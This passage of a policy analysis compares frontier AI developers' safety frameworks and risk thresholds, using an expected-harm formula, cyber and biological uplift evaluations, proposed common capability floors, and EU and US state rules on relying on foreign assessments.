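The framework also leaves out some dangers for reasons other than severity. To be in one of its main categories, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual damage to democratic debate is unlikely to meet the last condition. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, for example by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. EU officials may find this unsatisfying, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that their Code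 of Practice requires developers to address.

Anthropic gives no general figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal definitions like California's in separate documents. Its threshold for novel weapons is a little more concrete, referring to events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

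OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has much lower figures. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, the day the Illinois House passed its bill. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the framework as "expressly designed" to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. Crowell & Moring may be reading a little too much into the timing. The framework's introduction lists California's law and the EU Code as examples of the rules it is meant to satisfy, but not the laws of New York or Illinois. Since the three state laws are so similar, a framework written for California would satisfy much of the other two anyway.

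OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI's earlier Preparedness Framework set the harm figure at thousands of deaths. Although the figure is now lower, the capability tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

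That is hard to explain if OpenAI derived the abilities from the amount of harm. A model that could contribute to 50 deaths should normally be less capable than one that could contribute to thousands. More likely, the company first described abilities that seemed alarming and then attached whichever definition of harm suited the document. This is understandable, since nobody knows exactly which ability corresponds to 50 deaths, but another government can learn little from the figures about how cautious OpenAI is.

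In the second framework, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it, although the Code calls for measurable tiers for that risk. The document is only a public summary of what OpenAI gives the AI Office, so the full version may include them. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which provides a safety margin, but it does not state the margin's size.

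### What happens when a model crosses the highest threshold?

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A reader in 2025 might have taken "Critical" to mean the level of danger OpenAI would not tolerate.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

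Releasing Astra did not necessarily break OpenAI's promise, because development may continue once OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond if a model reached a Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore set its conditions for accepting a Critical model only when it was about to have one.

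A state with a stricter view might have wanted a model with those abilities to stay off the market until someone outside OpenAI confirmed that the safeguards worked. The framework allows this but does not require it.

### What if a rival has already released a similar model?

Until early 2026, Anthropic's safety commitment did not depend on what its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

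Anthropic dropped that approach in a rewrite on 24 February 2026. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argued that society cares about the total risk from AI, not about Anthropic's share of it. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The world might then be more dangerous than if Anthropic had continued. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

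This argument is reasonable if a pause would change only who is in the lead, but every developer can make it at the same time. Suppose three companies each have a model that they would hold back if they had no competitors. Each can cite the other two as its reason to release, and all three models end up on the market even though none of the companies thinks this is safe.

Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis. A company argues that its own risks are relatively lower once one considers "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The policy allows Anthropic to rely on this argument but makes it costly to do so. If the industry-wide risk is high and the argument helps to justify going ahead, Anthropic must explain in its risk report:

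- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report by themselves unless the argument plays a major role, in which case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. That promise could be useful to foreign governments, because they could then judge the total risk for themselves.

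An appendix describes how competition affects when Anthropic would delay a model. These commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, even if that requires a delay.

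In the appendix, Anthropic does not commit to delay if one close competitor is careless, though this is the case where a government would most want to know what the company would do. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

Under the marginal risk section of its framework, OpenAI may also reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

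How strict the last condition is depends on the competitor's safeguards. If a competitor published the weights of a dangerous model, users could remove most of its safeguards, and OpenAI could be more protective with very little effort. The only serious obstacle would then be the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

Clauses like these make a developer's verdict less stable for other states that rely on it. A model that was too risky in March could become acceptable in June because a company in a third country had released a riskier one. The model would be no safer, and a government that had relied on the March limit would need to notice that it had changed.

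### Why did Mythos 5.2 stay below the higher biological threshold?

Anthropic calls the lower biological and chemical threshold in the table CB-1 and the higher one CB-2. In November 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, meaning that the model could not replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon.

This judgement had been getting harder. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that the model fell short of CB-2, with "some uncertainty". Anthropic (2026) had also revised the threshold on 26 May to match the threat it had in mind more closely.

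*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2. Teams worked on one scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5.

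These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and mistook minor variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging what was new or important.

If CB-2 is about replacing a world-leading specialist, the low feasibility scores matter more than the time saved, because a specialist must be able to tell good ideas from bad ones. Anthropic's conclusion seems right on this evidence, and Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, agrees with it. But the teams also had significant problems with the software and tools around the model, which were not necessarily caused by the model itself. With better tools, they might have scored higher.

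Mowshowitz objects to the method more than to the result. He describes Anthropic's judgements about its risk categories as ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data and then decides whether it feels like enough. He asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold", and whether a feasibility score of 5 or 8 would have been enough. He also doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning of the day somebody overcomes the model's weaknesses.

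Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That may well be true, but it makes the verdict difficult for anyone else to reuse. A Canadian official with all of Anthropic's data could not check whether the company had applied its rule correctly, because the rule does not specify what result would count.

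The official might also prefer Microsoft's rule, whose High level requires only a "meaningful uplift" to an expert's ability to develop and deliver a novel threat. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 without safeguards comes close to that level, although the model was below CB-2.

If Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2, Anthropic's own plan would have required the company to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. The plan does not automatically ban release. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter and would probably require security against well-resourced attackers, but the company has not committed to follow them alone.

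The judgement also did not mean that Anthropic considered the model harmless. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 but with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2. A government could therefore accept that the model was below CB-2 and still disagree about which organisations should get Mythos 5.2.

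Mowshowitz does reject another of Anthropic's November decisions, that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so the estimate looks very close to the threshold.

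The two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not apply if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The company wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace would be weak evidence of that. But the clarification means that AI could be doing a great deal of Anthropic's research without triggering the threshold.

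### Why don't companies state how much risk they accept?

Developers give several reasons for describing abilities rather than stating probabilities. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, values the "important flexibility" of qualitative thresholds while understanding of the risks is still developing. OpenAI wants measurable thresholds, and abilities are easier to measure than risks.

Anthropic's experience suggests that even modest precision is hard to maintain. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer between the abilities a model had been tested for and those that would be dangerous. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to support it. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early.

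In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI score twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations and reasons.

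Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so immature science does not fully explain the low scores.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues think a company should state the maximum risk it will accept as a probability and a severity, then work out which test results would bring it close to that limit and how well its safeguards would then have to work. Instead, companies often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" in their frameworks without any measurable condition, or write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing.

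Their best argument is that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one. Its choice of safeguards implies a tolerance, but outsiders cannot easily tell what it is or notice when it changes. A developer that wrote down "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a thousand deaths" might be badly wrong about whether its model met that limit. But if it raised the figure to 1 in 1,000 the following year, everyone would know it had become less cautious.

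The companies could reply that a precise limit is of little use, or even misleading, if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it. That is a good reason not to let the limit alone decide releases, but it is less convincing as a reason not to publish one. A company could keep its capability thresholds and explain what level of harm it had in mind when it set them. Other states could then at least tell whether they were aiming for the same level of safety.

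Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether commitments existed but not how good they were, and that what a company writes may differ from what it does. Anthropic's models are therefore not necessarily four times as safe as Cohere's, even though its score of 34% is about four times as high. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, so Anthropic's score describes a version no longer in force.

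Stelling and colleagues did anticipate the problem with the rewrite, though. They found that several companies were already measuring risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. They also found commitments that had become weaker without clear justification. They concluded that the frameworks work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for letting outsiders hold them to account.

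Anthropic partly agrees with its critics here. It writes in its policy that one company's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. If countries do this through national regulation, Anthropic wants them to try to harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence, so that they do not compete to have the weakest rules.

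## How can the same test results produce opposite verdicts?

Two governments can agree on everything a test found and still disagree on whether the model is safe enough. The verdict also depends on who will get access to the model, what the government compares the model with, how much it trusts the estimate, and how much harm it will tolerate. A simple formula makes it possible to change these factors one at a time.

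Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the formula to translate companies' differently worded thresholds for misuse into a common unit, expected harm. They credit the underlying idea to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who recommended expected harm as the natural measure for such thresholds in 2024. The formula multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. It then subtracts the same product for a world without AI, and scales the difference according to how the developer releases the model:

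added harm = s × (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. The label 1 marks values with the model, and 0 marks values without AI. The release factor, s, is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public service. It is lower when the developer vets users, and can be higher for downloadable weights, because people can copy them, modify them and remove the safeguards. If there are several kinds of attack, the analyst adds up the harm from each.

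### One model, two states

In an invented example, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from firms. Of these, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, so the harm is $100 million a year. When a new model becomes available through a public service, the criminals make 1,500 attempts a year and 4% succeed. The harm rises to $300 million a year, so the model adds $200 million.

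States A and B agree on every fact about a model. State A tolerates up to $100 million a year in added harm and refuses the model, while State B tolerates up to $500 million and accepts it.

Each of the other rows in this table changes one thing from the first.

| What changes | Added harm compared with the limit | State A (limit $100 million) | State B (limit $500 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | Refuses | Accepts |
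| Only vetted users get access (factor 0.2) | $40 million | Accepts | Accepts |
| Anyone can download the weights (factor 3) | $600 million | Refuses | Refuses |
| The state applies a threefold safety margin | $600 million | Refuses | Refuses |
| The state counts only harm beyond a rival's model that adds $180 million | $20 million | Accepts | Accepts |

Changing how a model is released can lead both states to accept it or both to reject it, even if the model's abilities and each state's risk tolerance stay the same. If State A heard only that State B had "accepted the model", it would need to ask which version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers retest the affected parts of a model when they change how they release it, instead of relying on an earlier assessment.

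The safety margin reverses State B's verdict. Suppose B suspects that the testers missed some of the model's abilities and triples their harm estimate. It will then refuse any model with an original estimate above about $167 million, even though it still tolerates $500 million of actual harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers also keep different buffers between their evaluations and their thresholds, so two companies with identical written thresholds might act at different test scores.

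State A's reversal in the last row is harder to defend. A compares the new model with a world where criminals already have the rival's model, so it counts only $20 million of the $200 million. This assumes that criminals who use the new model would otherwise have used the rival's. If different criminals use the two models, the new one still adds the full $200 million, and A should refuse it by its own rule.

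*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) raises similar objections. Some risks grow with the number of users, and somebody might combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone. A company may also overestimate its rival's model or miss some of its safeguards, and wrongly conclude that it can relax its own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to this kind of comparison with competitors.

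*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use to measure marginal risk. They may compare a model with a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. A government that reads "no significant marginal risk" in a foreign report may therefore not know whether the underlying figure is closer to $200 million or $20 million.

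EU rules do not fully settle this either. Williams and colleagues think the Code of Practice allows companies to compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to protect a model against theft, but find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks.

### Who turns the test scores into probabilities?

The two states agreed that the model would raise the success rate to 4%, but no test measures that rate directly. Somebody has to estimate it from the scores, and people who see the same scores can give very different estimates.

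Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to estimate risk from benchmark results. The study used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve, then estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to create working malware, given that the chance without AI was 25%.

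The experts discussed their answers and could revise them, but still disagreed widely. They thought the models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65%. Only seven experts answered every question in this small pilot, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what was being asked. Better instructions would probably have narrowed the range somewhat.

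Even so, a range like this is wide enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose the model in the invented example helps only with malware, and everything else stays the same. If the chance of success at that step rises from 25% to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 2% to 3.2%, and the model adds $140 million in harm. If it rises to 65%, the overall rate is 5.2%, and the model adds $290 million. A state with a limit of $200 million would accept the model on the lower estimate and refuse it on the higher one.

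There is no agreement on who should make these estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists specialists in the field, professional forecasters and language models that simulate experts. It is still unclear whether good forecasters can usefully estimate how much a model would help with one step of a cyberattack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) encourages experts to consider not only the skills a given task needs, but also what else a model could do if it can solve that task. If A asked a panel of hackers and B asked a panel of forecasters, they could get different estimates from identical scores, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

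### What does the formula leave out?

The formula produces a yearly average, while the US state laws consider the damage from a single incident. In the invented example, 60 attacks succeed each year at $5 million each, far below the state laws' $1 billion threshold. Suppose a second model creates a 1% yearly chance of one attack costing $20 billion. Its expected harm is also $200 million a year, so State A would refuse both models and State B would accept both. A state that cared only about incidents above $1 billion would ignore the first model and worry about the second. It may have good reason, since a country can recover more easily from 60 ordinary extortion cases than from one attack that shuts down its hospitals.

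States also count different harms. If State A counts the manipulation of voters and State B does not, A might refuse a model even though both accept its extortion risk. A's objection would be hard to express in dollars, and Ziosi and colleagues note that economic losses, deaths, loss of trust and violations of rights may have no common unit. Some industries accept a higher risk in one place if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. It is unclear whether that makes sense for AI, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

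Some regulators use two limits instead of one. In British nuclear regulation, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If State B took this approach and $200 million fell in its middle range, it would ask what further safeguards would cost. It might refuse the model until the developer added a $10 million filter that halved the harm, which State A could not have predicted from the test results.

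Other apparent disagreements are only about which law applies. The EU presumes that a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations has systemic risk, but the US state laws do not cover it. The EU's presumption is based on the amount of computation and is not an estimate of harm. California may never have examined the model, so its exclusion from the state's law is not a finding that it is safe.

### What does the formula give for real cyberattacks?

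Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this cost among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to compromising national infrastructure. For each kind, they assumed a number of extra attacks that AI would cause and a success rate for those attacks.

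For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues took the success rate from tests on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's April report and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. They used the later result and assumed that 60% of the extra attacks would succeed.

The table gives their estimates of added harm per year.

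| Release condition | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
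| Use inside the company only | Below $0.01 billion | Below $0.01 billion | Below $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with the $1 billion figure from the state laws. They acknowledge that their figures are yearly totals and the laws' figure is for one incident, so a total of $67.9 billion does not mean that any single attack would meet the legal definition. Most of the total comes from small crimes.

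On this calculation, a government with a limit of $1 billion would refuse a public release but accept release to vetted users. The refusal is fairly robust, because the central estimate would have to be nearly 70 times too high for a public release to fall below the limit. The case for accepting vetted release is much weaker, because it rests on guesses about how well vetting works. For example, Anterola and colleagues assume, without measurements to support it, that vetting cuts the harm from the least skilled criminals to 0.1% of what it would be with public access. They calculate that safeguards would have to reduce overall exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to meet the $1 billion limit, and suggest that auditors check whether a company achieves that.

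The total depends little on the model's score on The Last Ones. Phishing, email fraud, simple malware and ransomware against smaller firms account for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion, and their success rates do not come from that test. Anterola and colleagues put the total at about $49.9 billion even for a model that never completed the network. A government with a limit of $1 billion would therefore refuse a public release whether the model scored 0 or 6 out of 10, and one with a limit of $100 billion would allow it either way. The score would change the verdict only for a government whose limit lay between about $50 billion and $68 billion.

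The calculation also omits the harm from existing criminals becoming more successful, which the general formula includes. It counts only the harm from extra attacks. In the invented example, it would count the 500 extra attempts, which cause $100 million in harm at a 4% success rate and $5 million per successful attack. State A would only just accept that amount, but it would refuse the $200 million that the full formula gives. If existing criminals in the paper's six less advanced categories also achieved the higher success rates, the total would be about $164 billion rather than $67.9 billion. Which figure is better depends on whether existing criminals would adopt the model, and they probably would if it helped them.

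Other problems make the estimate too high. The calculation assumes that AI does not help defenders, although the same model could find and fix weaknesses. If defensive AI cancelled out all the added harm from the simpler crimes, about $18 billion from attacks on large companies would remain. Most of that depends on the 60% success rate from a simulated network without active defenders. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied separate estimates for each phase of such an attack, they got only 8.4%. They do not claim to know which rate is right, but the lower one would reduce the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

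Nearly all the important inputs are the paper's own illustrative estimates, except for the worldwide cost of cybercrime and the result from The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody should use the numbers for release decisions without independent validation. The calculation can still show which assumptions matter. A government that received it from abroad could replace the success rate or the effect of vetting with its own estimate and see whether the verdict changed.

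### Could states at least share a minimum?

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a cybersecurity test, in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anterola and colleagues present this as a case of similar abilities leading to different responses. That is a fair description of the written rules, but in practice Anthropic also took precautions, releasing Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations.

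They propose a common floor that would apply to every company while leaving each free to be stricter. A model reaches the floor's lowest level for cyberattacks if it fully completes The Last Ones at least once within 100 million tokens, using the same testing setup and a number of attempts fixed in advance. A model that reaches this level needs stronger safeguards, but reaching it does not rule out release.

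The rule doesn't depend on the dollar estimates, which is a considerable advantage because they are so uncertain. Anterola and colleagues chose "any completion" because no model had managed one before 2026, and because a company could keep disputing whether the cut-off should be 5% or 10%.

Under one rule, a model has reached the capability floor only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. The rule is meant to prevent a verdict from depending on one lucky attempt, but it uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. With 1 success in 10 attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.25%, so a single success can still decide the verdict. If a model's true success rate is 5%, a laboratory that runs ten attempts has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one success. Two governments could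 therefore run the same test correctly on the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the floor. More attempts would help, and so would requiring several successes.

AI models have also become more capable since July. The two OpenAI models that AISI reported on in December took over a harder network in every completed run, so the lowest level probably no longer distinguishes between the leading models. The proposal has higher levels for models that can find unknown software flaws and for models that can break into well-defended systems on their own, but the triggers for these levels are less precise.

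Outside testers could check the lowest level today, but no authority can enforce it across companies. California, for example, can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks but not for missing a shared minimum.

### Why is there no number for biology?

Anterola and colleagues could not set a floor for biological weapons. They use the same formula, with casualties instead of dollars, and divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it as a weapon, delivering it and evading detection. The attackers have to succeed at every stage, so their overall chance of success is the product of their chances at each stage.

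It therefore matters which stage AI helps with. If attackers already have a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect help there can at most double their overall chance of success. If preparing the weapon succeeds only 1% of the time, perfect help with that stage could raise their overall chance a hundredfold. Language models have so far helped most with information, while several later stages depend on materials and hands-on laboratory skill. But automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design may be weakening those barriers. Attackers may also have several ways to acquire or deliver a pathogen, and a calculation that allows for only one would underestimate their chances.

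Analysts can compare their estimates for cyberattacks with crime statistics, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no data to compare with. No existing test covers the whole process while also having room for higher scores and independent support. On a benchmark of virology knowledge, leading models scored about 52% and experts about 22%, but these scores are weak evidence of whether somebody with such a model could prepare and deliver a weapon.

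In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. A government with a warning level of 1.9 would have concluded from the same trial that Opus 4.5 had crossed it. The samples were small and the published figures had no confidence intervals, so 1.97 is hard to distinguish from 2.

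Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future floor that could apply when a model at least doubled the estimated chance of a successful attack, with most of the increase coming from acquiring materials, preparing the weapon or delivering it. Nobody has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates this floor would need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the participants in Paris had warned against applying the same standard to areas with different evidence, and biology seems to be a good example.

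### How fast is too fast?

Automated AI research does not fit the formula because it could increase many risks at once. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a floor based on the speed of progress. The floor is met when AI speeds progress up to five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

Anterola and colleagues derive their minimum from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level is a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the usual rate, which the company describes as two years' progress in one. If "several months" means three, both thresholds produce the same extra progress, because three months at five times the usual rate and a year at double the rate each add 12 months of progress beyond the usual amount. Anterola and colleagues chose the faster rate because it takes a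 more capable AI to reach it, so every company should be able to accept it as a minimum.

The measure of progress here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. That is about 43.6 points a year, compared with about 16.4 between two earlier Claude models. Progress had sped up by a factor of 2.66, well short of the floor of five. To reach that floor, Mythos Preview would have had to gain about 30 points instead of 16.

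A government that used a factor of two as its warning level would find 2.66 worrying, while one that used the common floor would not. The 2.66 figure does not by itself show that Mythos Preview crossed Anthropic's threshold, because the speed-up might not last a year and the index cannot distinguish a speed-up caused by AI from one caused by more computing power. Anterola and colleagues also read the scores from a chart and based the earlier trend on only two models, so the factor could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

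A minimum standard that every company already accepts will tend to match the most tolerant company's standard. If States A and B chose a common limit in the same way, it would be B's $500 million. They would agree to refuse any model above that limit, but A would still refuse models between $100 million and $500 million that B accepts.

### When would more data end the disagreement?

In the invented example, better data would make A and B agree only if it moved the estimated harm outside the range between their limits. Suppose researchers found that the model led to only 1,100 attempts, of which 2.5% succeeded. The added harm would be $37.5 million, and both states would accept the model. If they instead confirmed the original estimate of $200 million beyond doubt, A would still refuse and B would still accept.

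Researchers could in principle find out how many more attacks a model causes, how well vetting keeps criminals out, and whether criminals who lose access to one model switch to another. Better tests could also reduce the need for a safety margin. If State B trusted its testers enough to use a margin of two instead of three, it would compare $400 million with its limit and accept the model.

Data cannot settle whether one huge disaster is worse than many small crimes with the same total cost, or whether harm from a rival's model should count as part of the background. Even if researchers showed that the rival adds exactly $180 million, A would still have to decide whether it had agreed to accept that. Stelling and colleagues object to developers tying their risk tolerance to their competitors' behaviour. The objection seems right for governments too, because if they did the same, the most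 reckless developer on the market would determine how much risk everyone accepts.

Even the factual disagreements about biological weapons may last, because much of the missing evidence could come only from attacks that everyone wants to prevent. Two governments might have to judge the same model using risk estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and neither could prove the other wrong.

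## What does the law let one authority take from another?

Neither EU law nor the three US state laws let an authority accept a foreign government's verdict on a frontier model in place of its own. They do allow more limited reliance, such as using a foreign testing body or treating compliance with one set of rules as compliance with another. Trade law encourages states to accept each other's rules and test results, but the importing state chooses how much protection it wants, and lawyers disagree about whether the most relevant trade agreement covers AI models.

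### Foreign testers in EU law

The AI Act's clause on foreign assessors applies to high-risk AI systems, such as AI in certain medical devices. Some of these systems need a certificate from an independent "notified body" before they go on sale. *Article 39* allows a body in a country outside the EU to do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

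If the EU made such an agreement with South Korea, a laboratory in Seoul could assess a Korean company's diagnostic software against the EU's requirements. The EU would rely on the laboratory's competence and honesty, but not on Korean views about how much risk patients should bear.

Under Recital 127, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, found that the EU does not promote AI governance in its free trade or digital economy agreements, which would be an obvious place for mutual recognition.

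The Act has no similar clause for general-purpose models, and notified bodies play no part in the rules on them. A developer can release a frontier model in the EU without a certificate, so a foreign certificate would have nothing to replace. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce these rules. Under Article 92, it evaluates models itself or appoints independent experts to do so.

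The selection rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 do not seem to prevent it from appointing a foreign institute such as AISI as one of those experts. The Commission can choose experts through an open call or from the Act's scientific panel. It has to consider their links to AI providers, including any contracts over the previous 12 months. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers and AISI depends on developers' goodwill, so the institutes with the most experience might also have the most links for it to consider. An institute would have to keep what it learned confidential, presumably even from its own ministers. It would be testing for the Commission, which would still reach its own verdict.

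Officials can also read foreign test results without appointing anyone. The AI Office might start its own evaluation because of those results, but it would find them harder to use as proof. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and must normally show it every document cited in them, with confidential parts removed. If the case relied on a secret CAISI report about an OpenAI model, the US government might have to let OpenAI's lawyers read some of it. The Commission could use AISI's published results without this problem.

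### Federal rules in place of state rules

All three US state laws let developers follow a federal standard instead of some or all of the state's own requirements. The state must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. The conditions in the table come from AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and from the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

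| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state designate a federal standard? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes |
| State duties that the standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| What the standard must require on incident reporting | Substantially equivalent or stricter rules | Substantially equivalent or stricter rules | Substantially equivalent or stricter rules |
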